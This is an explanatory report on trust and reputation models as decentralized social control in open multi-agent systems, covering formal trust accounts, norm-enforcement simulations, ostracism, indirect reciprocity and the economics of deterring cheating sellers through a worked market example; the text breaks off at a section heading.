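# Trust and reputation models as decentralized social control in open agent systems

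## What trust and reputation models do in an open agent system

Trust and reputation models are procedures a software agent uses to estimate how another agent will behave and to decide whether to deal with it. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, its principal, without step-by-step instruction. It may buy computing time, book freight or hire other programs for parts of a job. Trust models rely mainly on the agent's own dealings and reputation models on what other agents report, but many designs use both, and the distinction between the two kinds varies among researchers. Researchers on multi-agent systems, who study programs that must deal with one another to reach their goals, began to develop the subject in the 1990s, as trade moved onto the internet.

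Trust and reputation models matter most in an open agent system, where agents with different owners and aims can join and leave and no common authority controls them. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes the consequences of this openness. Because the agents serve different owners, a designer should expect each to pursue its own advantage. Because they come and go freely, an agent can sell poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer has paid, and return under a new identity with a clean record. An agent choosing a partner can rarely learn enough about the candidates to calculate what they will do, so it has to act on an estimate.

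### Hard and soft security

A password check shows who an agent is, but not how it will behave once inside. In *Reactive Security and Social Control*, Rasmusson, Rasmusson and Janson described the same problem with programs that people download from strangers. Cryptography can authenticate the sender and guarantee that nobody has altered the code, but it cannot determine whether the code is hostile. They did not expect vetting to solve the problem either, because certifying every program would delay new services and even bug fixes, and a well-intentioned program can still do damage through a bug or in a setting its author did not anticipate.

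Rasmusson and colleagues therefore distinguished hard security from soft security. Hard security mechanisms, such as passwords, do not reconsider a privilege after granting it. Soft security grants privileges as an agent needs them and takes the current risk into account each time. For example, a supplier practises soft security when it shortens a customer's credit after a late payment. Soft security covers more than reputation, since they also included the monitoring of a program while it runs.

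They objected to leaving the reconsidering to a trusted third party, a service that certification companies already offered at the time, because it puts both sides of a deal in the hands of a central body and leaves open why anyone should trust that body. They wanted all parties to build up reputations together. This is a form of social control, in which members of a group, rather than a central authority, keep one another to its norms. A norm is a shared standard of what agents ought to do, against which others judge their conduct, and a sanction is a cost that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm. Rasmusson and Janson (1996), in *Simulated social control for secure Internet commerce*, had already applied the idea to electronic trade, where the natural sanction is to refuse further dealings.

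Social control is one of three complementary approaches to protecting agents that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011) distinguish in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*. The security approach uses signatures, encryption and proof of identity. In the institutional approach, a central authority watches and punishes. In the social approach, the agents themselves refuse bad partners. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir say an institution can check whether an action was allowed, forbidden or required, but leaves aside the quality of a dealing, because quality depends on what each agent wanted from it. This is a little too strong, since human arbitrators do judge quality, though their fees may be too high for a small sale.

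### A market in which a single deal fails

Suppose a buyer agent wants a job done and a seller agent offers to do it for 10, paid in advance. The job is worth 15 to the buyer if the seller does it properly and 0 if the seller skimps. Doing it properly costs the seller 6, and skimping costs it 1. The buyer cannot tell which the seller will do until after paying.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Both together |
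|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | +5 | +4 | +9 |
| Skimped work | −10 | +9 | −1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the buyer and seller meet only once and nobody else ever hears about the deal. The seller earns 4 by doing honest work and 9 by skimping, so it gains 5 by cheating. A buyer that can work this out expects to lose the 10 it would pay, so it does not buy. Both end with nothing, although an honest deal would have left them 9 better off in total. Payment on delivery does not solve the problem, because the buyer could gain 10 by keeping the finished work and not paying. An enforceable contract would solve it, but that requires an authority with power over both parties.

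The deal can fail even when some sellers are honest by nature. If the buyer believes a seller will do the work properly with probability *p*, its expected gain is 15*p* − 10, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. In a market where half the sellers are honest, a buyer who picks one at random loses 2.5 on average, so it stays out, and honest and dishonest sellers both lose the sale.

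Two things could rescue the market. Buyers might get information that raises their estimate for particular sellers above two thirds, or skimping might come to have a consequence that changes the seller's calculation. A reputation mechanism is meant to provide both through the same reports.

### Two accounts of trust

Trust here means one agent's estimate that another will do what it is relied on to do, together with the decision to rely on it. Researchers who write that a program "believes" something about a partner usually mean that it stores a value and acts on it. The mechanism works the same way whether or not software can trust in any fuller sense.

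Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist, gave the first widely used formal account in 1994. In *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later open textbook, he restates it as two questions: how much trust does the agent have, and how much does it need? Trust is a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but never reaching +1, because Marsh held that an agent with total trust would have stopped weighing evidence at all. An agent has a basic trust, which is its general disposition; a general trust in each partner it knows; and a situational trust in that partner for a particular task. A stranger starts at the level of basic trust if the agent has nothing else to go on. The answer to the first question is then

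situational trust = utility × importance × estimate of general trust.

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much it wants the thing to happen. The estimate comes from memory. A level-headed agent averages its past experiences with the partner, while an optimist takes the best of them. The second question has its own formula, the cooperation threshold:

threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance.

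The agent makes a deal if its situational trust exceeds the threshold. Suppose a buyer rates the utility of a job at 0.5, its importance at 0.8 and its general trust in the seller at 0.6, which gives a situational trust of 0.24. With a perceived risk of 0.3 and a perceived competence of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.27, so the buyer declines. If its general trust were 0.7, its situational trust would be 0.28 and it would accept.

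Another weakness is that importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The buyer deals whenever utility times general trust exceeds risk over competence, regardless of how much the job matters to it. The 1994 version added the trust estimate to competence in the denominator, which does not remove the problem, and Marsh conceded that some negative values then gave nonsensical thresholds. The model's structure has lasted, with a graded trust estimate compared against a threshold that depends on the stakes. In the example market, the payoffs set this threshold at two thirds without any judgement of importance or risk, at least for a buyer that cares only about its average gain.

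Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, thought a number alone was not enough to represent trust. They had already described trust as a bet in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems). *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) gives a fuller account, in which trust is the mental side of delegation, the set of beliefs that makes one agent willing to hand part of its own plan to another. The truster believes that the other agent is competent to do the task, that it is willing and will actually do it, and that relying on it is necessary or at least better than not relying on it. To be willing, the other agent must both intend to act and persist in that intention.

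They calculate the degree of trust as the product of the strengths of three beliefs: that the other agent will have the opportunity, that it has the ability, and that it will act. Multiplying them assumes that the three are independent, which is doubtful in a market like the one above, where a more skilled seller may also find honest work cheaper and so be less tempted to skimp. The degree of trust is continuous, but the agent must either rely on the other or not, and its choice also depends on how much risk it will accept. Some agents may refuse a deal whose worst outcome is too bad, however unlikely that outcome is and however good the average.

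Castelfranchi and Falcone were responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce if it only means a calculated chance that the other party will perform. They agree that this would follow, but deny that trust is only that. Take two sellers, each with a 0.7 chance of doing the job properly. The first always tries but sometimes lacks the skill, while the second has the skill but sometimes chooses to skimp. A buyer that looks only at average gain will treat them alike, and for that buyer nothing is lost by dropping the word "trust". Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that real agents may accept one and refuse the other at the same overall risk, which is plausible, though they argue it from examples, not measurements. Their second reply, that the two sellers need different remedies, matters more to a designer. Fear of losing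 future business may make the second seller honest, but it cannot give the first seller a skill it lacks, and the most that reputation can do there is steer buyers elsewhere.

The two groups also disagree about which situations involve trust. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other agent will keep its word, or reciprocate, when it could gain by defecting. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject definitions that require such a temptation, arguing that partners in a joint plan with a common goal still depend on each other and can fail each other. The seller in the example market has a temptation worth exactly 5, so both definitions cover it.

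### Image, reputation and witnesses

An agent can evaluate a partner from its own dealings or from what others report. Suppose buyer A has hired a seller three times and received skimped work once. A's resulting evaluation is its image of the seller. If A describes those dealings to buyer B, A is a witness, an agent that reports its experience of one agent to another. B may then form its own image of the seller, or it may only note that the seller has a reputation for skimping.

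Reputation in the strict sense is what is said of an agent in a group, which members may pass on without believing it. In *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, Conte and Paolucci distinguish it from image. An image is an agent's direct evaluation of another, while a reputation is a belief about others' beliefs that spreads from agent to agent. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) built this distinction into a computational system, *Repage*. They saw it as a way to let an agent stay autonomous, by choosing partners on its own images, while still adapting to the society around it. A witness that asserts an image can be wrong or lying about its own experience, while an agent that repeats a reputation claims only that others say it. Reputation is therefore easier to pass on, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible for it, which matters when a group uses reputation to uphold its norms.

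### The working cycle

One round of the mechanism starts with an interaction in which the buyer pays 10 and the seller skimps and keeps 9. The buyer then reports this, either to a central record or to other buyers it meets. In the third step, someone combines the report with earlier ones into a score, which estimates how the seller will behave. A global score, as on the auction site eBay, is the same for every observer. A personalized score differs between buyers because each buyer computes it from its own dealings, and perhaps from reports it has heard. The fourth step is the choice of partner, in which buyers whose estimate for this seller has fallen below two thirds buy from others. The last step is the changed incentive. A seller that foresees these refusals must weigh the 5 it gains by skimping against the 4 it loses with each honest deal it misses. One lost deal is not enough to deter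 it, but two cost it 8, which is enough if the seller gives later losses the same weight as present gains.

Giardini, a sociologist at the University of Groningen, links reputation both to selecting trustworthy partners among people unlikely to meet again and to the distributed control and sanctioning of cheats. Selection protects buyers even from sellers that never respond to incentives, such as incompetent or broken ones, while control works only on sellers that care about future trade. Rasmusson and colleagues noted that such sellers lose income when they lose their reputation, and concluded that reputation requires identity. Nobody has to issue that identity, since any agent can create an unforgeable one with a digital signature and build a record by reusing it. But an agent can also take a new identity for every transaction, and a seller that does so has no record.

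The step from score to choice is the easiest to neglect. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report a survey in which Balke and colleagues divided the time between two transactions into five stages: recording the conduct, rating it, storing the rating, recalling it, and adapting future behaviour. The survey sorted models by the first four stages but could not do so for the fifth, because the models it covered offered no clear strategy for acting on their results. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir partly disagree, noting that some models contain such a strategy implicitly while others leave it to the agent's own decision-making. Either way, even an elaborate scoring formula will not deter bad conduct in a market if buyers keep hiring whoever is cheapest.

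Designing or evaluating a trust and reputation mechanism involves a sequence of tasks. The designer first chooses which norms the mechanism will uphold, then sets the penalty so that a cheat loses more in trade than it gains by cheating. The next task is to set up identities, with rules for newcomers that prevent a cheat from starting afresh without penalty. Witnesses need a reason to report, and to report truthfully. The mechanism must combine their reports with the agent's own experience into an estimate good enough to act on. It must also withstand Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many identities, and collusion, in which several parties agree to misreport or to favour one another. The designer tests the mechanism before launch and audits it in use. If the participants are agents that use a large language model (LLM) to make decisions, someone must also check whether they respond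 to reputation as the design assumes. Finally, the designer decides which parts of governing the agents reputation can handle and assigns the rest to other institutions.

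## Deciding which norms reputation should uphold

A reputation score summarises how far an agent has kept to some standard of conduct, so a designer has to settle the standard before choosing a formula. Suppose a seller in the example market has done ten jobs properly but delivered five of them a day late. Buyers that treat lateness as a breach will report that it kept its side half the time, while others will report a perfect record. Since the threshold for hiring is two thirds, a buyer relying on the first kind of report would not hire the seller, but one relying on the second would. Averaging equal numbers of both reports gives 0.75, which matches neither reading. DiTosto's doctoral thesis on gossip and cooperation includes this dependence on norms in its definition of reputation as what others believe an agent to be, according to given social norms, as evaluations of it spread.

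A norm also needs someone to enforce it. If buyers kept paying in advance but couldn't tell sellers apart, sellers that obeyed the norm would give up the 5 per job they could gain by skimping, and nothing would stop their rivals from exploiting the trust that honest work creates.

### Fines or refusals

*A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) distinguishes systems in which the designer can stop a forbidden action before it happens from systems in which others can only react afterwards. If every message passes through trusted software, that software can reject the forbidden ones. In an open agent system, each owner controls its own agents, so norms have to be enforced through sanctions and rewards.

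An institution in the example market would inspect disputed jobs, decide which sellers had skimped, and fine them more than the 5 they gained. It would have to see the work and be able to collect the fines. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) rejects fines because collecting them requires some hold over the agent, which is hard to reconcile with its autonomy, especially when agents run on different platforms. Peers need much less power, since a buyer that received skimped work can stop hiring the seller and warn other buyers without anyone's permission. But the seller cannot know in advance how heavy the penalty will be, because that depends on who hears about the work and how each of them interprets what they hear.

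Grizard and colleagues included this difference in their notation, which they adapted from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. A *rule* comes from an authority and specifies a context, a required task, a reward and a penalty. A *convention* rests on a shared belief in the group and specifies only the context and the task, because each agent decides for itself how to react to a breach. Rewards and penalties in their system are changes in reputation, even for rules.

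They detect rule breaches by pairing every agent with a controller, a second program that checks the agent's messages against the rules and shares its findings with other controllers. In their experiments, communities formed and excluded the badly behaved agents. But they assume that a trusted third party deploys the controllers, so only the punishment is decentralised, not the monitoring, and Rasmusson and colleagues' objection to trusted third parties applies here too. A controller could also detect that a seller never answered an order, but probably not that it delivered poor work, since messages alone may not reveal the quality of a job.

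### What it costs to obey

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, simulated agents competing for food on a grid to study who bears the burden of a norm when only some agents follow it. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, later reprogrammed the model and described it in detail. In his version, fifty agents share a ten-by-ten grid with 25 items of food, each worth 20 units of energy. Moving uses 1 unit, and an attack takes 4 from both the attacker and the victim. Eating takes several turns, during which a neighbour may attack, and the stronger agent gets the food. When new food appears, the nearest agent counts as its owner.

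The original model had three types of agent. Blind agents attack any neighbour that holds food. Strategic agents attack only neighbours that are no stronger than themselves. Normative agents do the same but never take food from its owner. In populations of a single type, the normative one did best. Its average strength at the end was 5,585, against 4,727 for strategic agents and 4,287 for blind ones, and its inequality was about a third of the strategic population's. (Hales calls these strength figures totals, but the figures for mixed populations only make sense as averages.)

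Normative agents fell far behind when they shared the grid with strategic agents, because they left owners' food alone while the strategic agents took theirs. Castelfranchi and colleagues then let normative agents remember cheats. A normative agent that was attacked while eating its own food recorded the attacker as a cheat and stopped respecting the attacker's ownership. In a further version, normative agents that met as neighbours also pooled their records, ignoring anyone they had already recorded as a cheat. The table gives average strength when half the agents were strategic cheats. The original figures in its first row come from the earlier simulation by Conte and Castelfranchi (1995).

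| What norm followers know | Cheats, original | Norm followers, original | Cheats, Hales | Norm followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheats | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| Own experience only | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Own and neighbours' experience | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

In the original, private memory helped norm followers considerably. In Hales's version it added only 70, about half the standard deviation between runs, although he reports reproducing this benefit. He suspects the advantage shrank because his agents acted one at a time in random order, whereas the original's acted simultaneously. He found his figures closer to those in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999), where agents also acted in sequence.

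The effect of communication is much more robust. In both versions, cheats lost about 1,000 and norm followers gained about 1,000, so communication mostly shifted the burden of the norm from the followers to the cheats. Castelfranchi and colleagues also report that without communication, norm followers never matched the cheats, even on a very crowded grid, which suited them best.

Reputation removed most of the disadvantage of obeying the norm, but cheats still did better in every row of the table. The sanction was mild, since a cheat lost only the norm's protection and could go on eating. The example market can punish more severely, because a seller that loses its buyers loses its income.

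### Gossip and its errors

The agents in the 1998 model treated a name they had heard exactly like a name they had recorded themselves. Conte and Paolucci's later distinction between image and reputation matters for enforcement because an agent that only repeats what others say doesn't vouch for it, and so has less to fear from the seller if the story is wrong. Even agents that have never met the seller will therefore pass the story on. Paolucci and Conte argue in *Reputation* that most accounts underestimate this transmission, and the simulation results support them, since communication nearly closed the gap.

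The same freedom lets mistakes spread. If one buyer wrongly accuses a seller and nine others repeat the story, an eleventh buyer may count one accusation as ten separate reports. Only the first buyer may have lied, and nobody has to correct the error. The 1998 model left this problem out because its agents never lied. They also never removed a name from their records, so a single false accusation would be permanent. It would also lead to more false records, because norm followers would attack the innocent agent, which would then record them as cheats.

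Hales produced a breakdown of this kind by attaching reputations to groups. He divided the fifty agents into groups, and one offence by any member gave the whole group a permanent bad name. This worked very well when each group contained only cheats or only norm followers. With two such groups and communication, norm followers reached 4,559 against 3,730 for the cheats, because one offence was now enough to warn everyone about 25 cheats. With individual reputations, norm followers had not overtaken the cheats. When Hales then swapped one agent from each group, the norm followers fell to 3,993 and the cheats rose to 4,146. Norm followers retaliated against innocent members of the other group, their victims counted the retaliation as cheating, and soon both groups had a bad name.

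A market that gave all of one owner's agents a single score would run the same risk. The score would warn buyers early if the agents behaved alike, but one faulty agent could ruin the reputation of the rest.

### Detecting breaches and shutting out offenders

Two lines of work replace the simulation's simple record of attacks with mechanisms for detecting breaches. The first is L.I.A.R. (Muller and Vercouter, 2008), designed for open systems without a central authority. It represents what agents say to one another as social commitments, which are undertakings from one agent to another that observers can record. Agents use norms and policies to define which interactions are acceptable and to evaluate those they observe. Any agent can then use a reputation model to sanction a peer by lowering its standing.

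An observer can check an agent's commitments against each other without knowing what goes on inside the agent. If a seller tells one buyer that it has finished a job and tells another that it never took the order, the two commitments conflict. Muller and Vercouter used such conflicts to detect lies and update trust in the speaker. Their paper *Using Social Commitments to Control the Agents' Freedom of Speech* (2006) sets out obligations for communication and a decentralised way to detect breaches of them. In tests on a peer-to-peer network, the L.I.A.R. model computed reputations quickly and precisely, and agents used them to isolate harmful peers and find good ones. Such checks suit norms about honesty in communication. They don't catch poor work unless the seller also makes a claim about its quality that someone can test.

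The second line of work is on ostracism. In the 2009 model of Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues, agents form a network and must find a path through it to reach a partner, so the agents along the way can refuse passage. An agent that enforces the norm can do four things:

- *avoid* known violators as partners;
- *block* them by not showing them its own contacts;
- *protect* others by leaving known violators out when someone asks for partners;
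- *inform* the agents along the path when a violation occurs.

If every agent only avoids violators, an agent can cheat each of the others once, so 100 agents allow at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 violations. If every agent does all four, an agent can cheat at most once through each of its neighbours, because that neighbour learns of the offence and closes the route. In a network with 500 links, the limit is 1,000 violations, two per link. In the example market, a cheat with ten neighbours could skimp at most ten times and keep 90. With avoidance alone, it could skimp 99 times and keep 891.

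These limits assume that everyone enforces. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues dropped that assumption in 552,960 simulations, in which enforcers made up between 10% and 50% of the agents. Raising the share of enforcers from 10% to 50% cut the violation rate by 17.8 percentage points. Protecting others reduced it by 7.4 points, blocking by 3.1 and informing by only 0.3. In long runs, where there were more rounds than agents, informing slightly increased violations, because violators learned from the reports who the enforcers were and interacted with other agents instead.

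This seems to contradict the food simulation, where exchanging information made most of the difference. I think the explanation is that the cheats in the food simulation did not look for victims that kept no records.

In the network model, both parties sign a record of each dealing, and only agents on the path can verify it. Accusations therefore come with evidence but reach few agents, whereas gossip reaches many more without evidence.

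The network experiments test how well a group contains offenders, but provide little evidence about deterrence, because the violators broke the norm as often as they could regardless of the consequences. The earlier *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006) found that complete ostracism was not always possible, though the mechanism still greatly reduced the number of victims. Both depend on agents remembering offenders and turning them away, which takes effort that an agent can leave to others. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that a second norm requiring agents to enforce the first does not solve this problem, because someone must then enforce the second.

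### Whether refusing a cheat is an offence

Research on indirect reciprocity offers a partial answer. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps another and is later helped by a third party that has learned of it. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 with a rule called image scoring. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses to help, whoever the partner is. (The score is public, so in this report's terms it is a reputation, not an image.) Under the alternative rule, standing, which goes back to Robert Sugden, an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing to help a partner that has one.

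Suppose every agent in the example market both buys and sells, and agents deal only with partners whose score is at least 0. Agent C has skimped three times and has a score of −3. It now orders a job from B, whose score is 0, and offers to pay in advance. If B refuses, it gives up a gain of 4.

Under image scoring, B's refusal also lowers its score to −1. When B next orders a job from A, A turns it down and drops to −1 as well, and then D turns A down, although none of the three has cheated anyone. If B foresees this, it does better to serve C, earn the 4 and raise its score to 1. Other agents have the same reason to serve C, so the cheat goes unpunished.

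Under standing, B keeps its good reputation after refusing C, and A accepts B's order. But B still loses the 4, so it is free to punish C but has no reason to. Stern judging, a stricter rule, gives B a reason by also lowering the reputation of agents that serve a known cheat.

| What B does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a partner in good repute | Good | Good | Good |
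| Refuses a partner in good repute | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Serves a known cheat | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a known cheat | Bad | Good | Good |

Under stern judging, B loses 4 by refusing C but keeps later deals worth 4 each, so B gains by refusing if serving C would have lost it at least two of those deals. One score then covers both cheating and failing to punish cheats, so the designer needs no separate enforcement norm.

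All three rules record the same acts and differ only in what an agent should do when it meets a cheat. That is a choice of norm, and a designer who counts refusals as bad service has already made it, probably without noticing.

Image scoring does need less information. Under the other two rules, an observer must know C's record as well as B's action. If A has not heard about C, it sees only that B turned down an order, and it marks B down even though A and B follow the same rule. A system that uses standing should therefore store the reason for each refusal along with the refusal. An agent could then falsely claim that anyone it treated badly was a cheat, so the quality of reports matters even more than under image scoring.

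### When the norm is unfair

Peers can enforce a bad norm as effectively as a good one. Suppose the sellers in the example market, which also buy from one another, come to treat any price below 10 as a breach. A seller that charged 8 would still earn 2 on honest work, and its buyer would gain 7 instead of 5. The other sellers refuse to deal with it and spread its name, just as they would if it had skimped, so it raises its price and buyers pay 2 more for each job. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, useful or not, if agents also punish those who fail to punish. Stern judging penalises agents that fail to punish, so the rule that best supports enforcement also makes a bad norm hardest to abandon.

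Gossip can make this worse. Because agents may pass on a reputation without believing it, a norm can survive after most members have privately rejected it. Each seller might think the price rule is foolish and still repeat that the cheaper seller is disreputable, for fear of being called disreputable too.

A designer can test a norm before adopting it by asking what would happen if everybody obeyed it. The ownership norm in the food simulation was arbitrary, since it favoured whichever agent was nearest, yet a population that followed it was stronger and more equal. The price rule fails this test because a job priced at 10 creates the same total gain of 9 as a job priced at 8, and buyers who value the work at 9 now go without. The test is only a first filter, though, because a norm can raise the average while harming a minority.

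A second reply separates writing the norms from enforcing them. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, observe that a central authority may issue regulations or participants may decide them democratically, and that peers can enforce them in either case. Grizard and colleagues included a procedure for groups to revise their conventions. Tuomela held that rules override conventions when the two conflict, though he thought it was an empirical question which of them prevails in practice. An authority could thus ban the price agreement, but it would have more trouble making sellers trade with the one they had shunned. Whether it should try is a matter for the institutions that work alongside reputation.

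Limiting peer enforcement to norms that anyone can verify, such as a maximum file size, would prevent some abuse, because an accuser would have to show a breach. Verifiable norms can still be unfair, however. A list of banned words is easy to check but may silence people for bad reasons. Personalized scores better protect agents that disagree with a norm, because those agents can ignore breaches they do not care about and trade with others who share their view. A single global score removes that choice, so a seller that the majority dislikes loses buyers who would have been happy to hire it.

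## Making cheating cost more than it gains

In the example market, losing two honest jobs outweighs the gain from skimping once, but only if the seller is sure that it will stay in business and that buyers will find out. A seller can rarely be sure of either, so the calculation needs a probability for each.

### The basic condition

Let *d* be the probability that a seller gets further business after any job, setting aside the effects of its own conduct. Its owner may switch it off, for example, or buyers may stop needing the service. An honest seller earns 4 on the present job, 4*d* on average on the next, 4*d*² on the one after, and so on, which adds up to V = 4/(1 − *d*). Let *q* be the probability that a skimped job comes to light and that buyers then refuse the seller for good. The seller compares

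- honest work: 4 + *d*V
- skimping once: 9 + *d*(1 − *q*)V

and honesty pays when *d* × *q* × V is at least 5.

At *d* = 0.9 the seller can expect ten jobs in all. V is 40 and the future trade at risk is 36. *q* must therefore be at least 5/36, or about 0.14, so buyers need to catch only about one skimped job in seven. The condition also rules out habitual skimping, because a seller that has skimped undetected faces the same choice on the next job.

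| *d* | Jobs expected | V | Future trade at risk | Smallest *q* that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | none |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 76 | 0.07 |

A designer can try to raise *q* through better detection or *d* through more frequent trade. The seller's profit margin matters just as much but is easier to overlook. If competition pushed the price down to 7, honest work would earn 1 while skimping still saved 5, and buyers would have to catch 56% of skimped jobs to deter it. At 6.5, even catching every skimped job would not be enough. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) reaches a similar condition and credits economists writing in the early 1980s with the idea that reputation disciplines a seller only if honest trade is profitable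 enough to be worth keeping.

This partly justifies the sellers who shunned a rival for charging 8. That rival has only 18 at stake, so buyers must catch 28% of its skimped jobs, instead of 14%, to deter it. But in a market that exposes half of all skimped jobs, it could charge 8 and still be deterred.

### Large jobs and last jobs

The future trade a seller risks by cheating does not grow with the size of the current job. At *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 the expected penalty is 18, which deters only cheating that gains less than 18. If costs rise in proportion to price, that covers jobs priced below 36. On a job priced at 100, skimping gains 50, which is more than all the seller's future trade is worth, so even certain exposure would not deter it. A seller could therefore build a spotless record on small jobs and then cheat on a large one.

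The simplest defence is for buyers to pay less in advance than the seller's reputation is worth to it. If the work allows it, a buyer can split a job priced at 100 into ten stages of 10 and check each before paying for the next. A score that shows the value of past jobs as well as their number also helps, since twenty good jobs at a price of 1 are weak evidence of how a seller will treat an order for 100.

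Deterrence also weakens as a seller nears its last job. Suppose a seller knows exactly how many jobs it has left, the buyers do not, and *q* is 0.5. On its last job it has no future earnings to lose, so it skimps and earns 9. On the second-to-last job, skimping gains 5 and loses an average of 4.5 (half of that 9), so it skimps again. On the third-to-last job, it expects to earn 13.5 from the two jobs after it, and skimping would lose an average of 6.75, so it works honestly. If *q* were only 0.14, the seller would skimp on its last six jobs.

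If buyers also know the end date, they may never order at all. Nobody would order the last job, so the seller would have no reason to protect its reputation on the one before, and nobody would order that either, and so on back to the first. David Kreps and other economists showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty can prevent this. If buyers think a few sellers are honest by nature, a self-interested seller gains by behaving like one until close to the end. In an agent market, buyers usually do not know when a seller will be retired, though its owner does. A deposit of 10, forfeited if the seller is exposed, would cancel the gain from skimping on the last job at *q* = 0.5, but someone both sides trust would have to hold it.

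### Enforcement among strangers

All of this depends on later buyers hearing about the cheat. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the theory of repeated games to agents that keep changing partners, and shows that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience.

Suppose every agent in the example market both buys and sells, and one of them skimps. Its victim stops cooperating with everybody, the agents that the victim treats badly do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, this contagion is the remedy for large groups, where agents know little of one another's past. Small groups can simply exclude the offender because members can see what each of them does.

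Contagion needs no scores or witnesses, but it would be a poor choice for software. If 100 agents meet in random pairs, the number that have stopped cooperating can at most double each round, so the breakdown takes at least seven rounds to reach everyone. A seller with *d* = 0.9 has less than an even chance of still trading by then. The punishment also falls on everyone, and a job spoiled by a bug would trigger it just as cheating would.

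Kandori's other main result is closer to how reputation systems work. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically, it can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. A buyer then needs to know only the seller's label. The result shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that agents will settle on a good one, since some mutually beneficial outcomes give one side much less than other outcomes would. It also depends on labels tracking conduct, which they do imperfectly in most markets.

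### When honest sellers get bad reports

An honest seller may get a bad report because a file arrived corrupted or the buyer misread the offer. Dellarocas studied this problem in a model of an auction site where buyers rate each sale as positive or negative and the site publishes how many recent ratings were negative. His later article, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, covers similar design choices.

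Suppose honest work in the example market draws a bad report with probability *a* = 0.1 and skimped work with probability *b* = 0.6. Skimping then raises the chance of a bad report by only 0.5, so each bad report must cost the seller at least

5 ÷ (*d* × (*b* − *a*)) = 5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.1

in future profit. An honest seller also pays this penalty after one job in ten. Its average loss is *a* × 5/(*b* − *a*), which comes to 1 per job, a quarter of its profit. Dellarocas proved that in his setting no mechanism that publishes a seller's past ratings, whole or in part, can reduce this loss. Better reports can. If only 1% of honest jobs drew bad reports and 99% of skimped jobs did, the loss would fall to 0.05 per job.

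Permanent exclusion costs much more than this minimum. About two thirds of honest sellers would draw at least one bad report in ten jobs, and each of them would then lose all its remaining trade. Buyers also lose if the supply of honest sellers shrinks, since each honest job creates a total gain of 9. A suspension can deter skimping at a lower cost. The table shows the effect of buyers refusing a seller for a fixed number of turns after each bad report, where a turn is one chance of a job and the seller survives from each turn to the next with probability 0.9.

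| Turns missed after a bad report | Value of trade to an honest seller | Expected loss from skimping once | Deters a gain of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.5 | 4.7 | no |
| 5 | 29.2 | 5.4 | yes |
| 10 | 25.2 | 7.4 | yes |
| For good | 21.1 | 9.5 | yes |

Five turns is the shortest suspension that deters skimping, and it leaves an honest seller almost 40% better off than permanent exclusion does. A designer should set a somewhat longer one, because *a* and *b* are only estimates. If skimped work drew bad reports 50% of the time instead of 60%, buyers would need to refuse the seller for seven turns. Suspending sellers for ten turns instead of five lowers an honest seller's lifetime payoff by 4, while a suspension one turn too short makes skimping profitable for every seller. The longer suspension also deters cheating for larger gains, although with reports this noisy even permanent exclusion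 deters only gains below 9.5.

In a decentralized market, nobody can order buyers to observe a seller's suspension. A buyer loses nothing by observing it if another seller offers the same terms. If none does, the buyer loses 5 by refusing to hire the suspended seller, and will be tempted to do so anyway unless it expects poor work.

In Dellarocas's solution, buyers expect some poor work. A seller with no negative ratings always works honestly, while one with negatives does so less often the more it has, and buyers lower their bids to match. The penalty is a discount because the price is set by auction instead of fixed at 10. In the example, with several buyers who each value the job at 15 and a site that shows only the latest rating, his formula gives a price of 15 after a good report and about 3.9 after a bad one, when buyers expect honest work only about a quarter of the time. A good rating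 on the discounted sale restores the full price.

Dellarocas also found that showing only the latest rating is as efficient as showing the full history. Old ratings add nothing to deterrence in his model because the seller's temptation to cheat depends only on the effect of its next rating. The result holds when buyers already know every seller's costs and skill. Where sellers differ in ability, as they would in most agent markets, a longer record helps buyers choose among them, and Dellarocas left that case open.

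### Why a long good record loses its force

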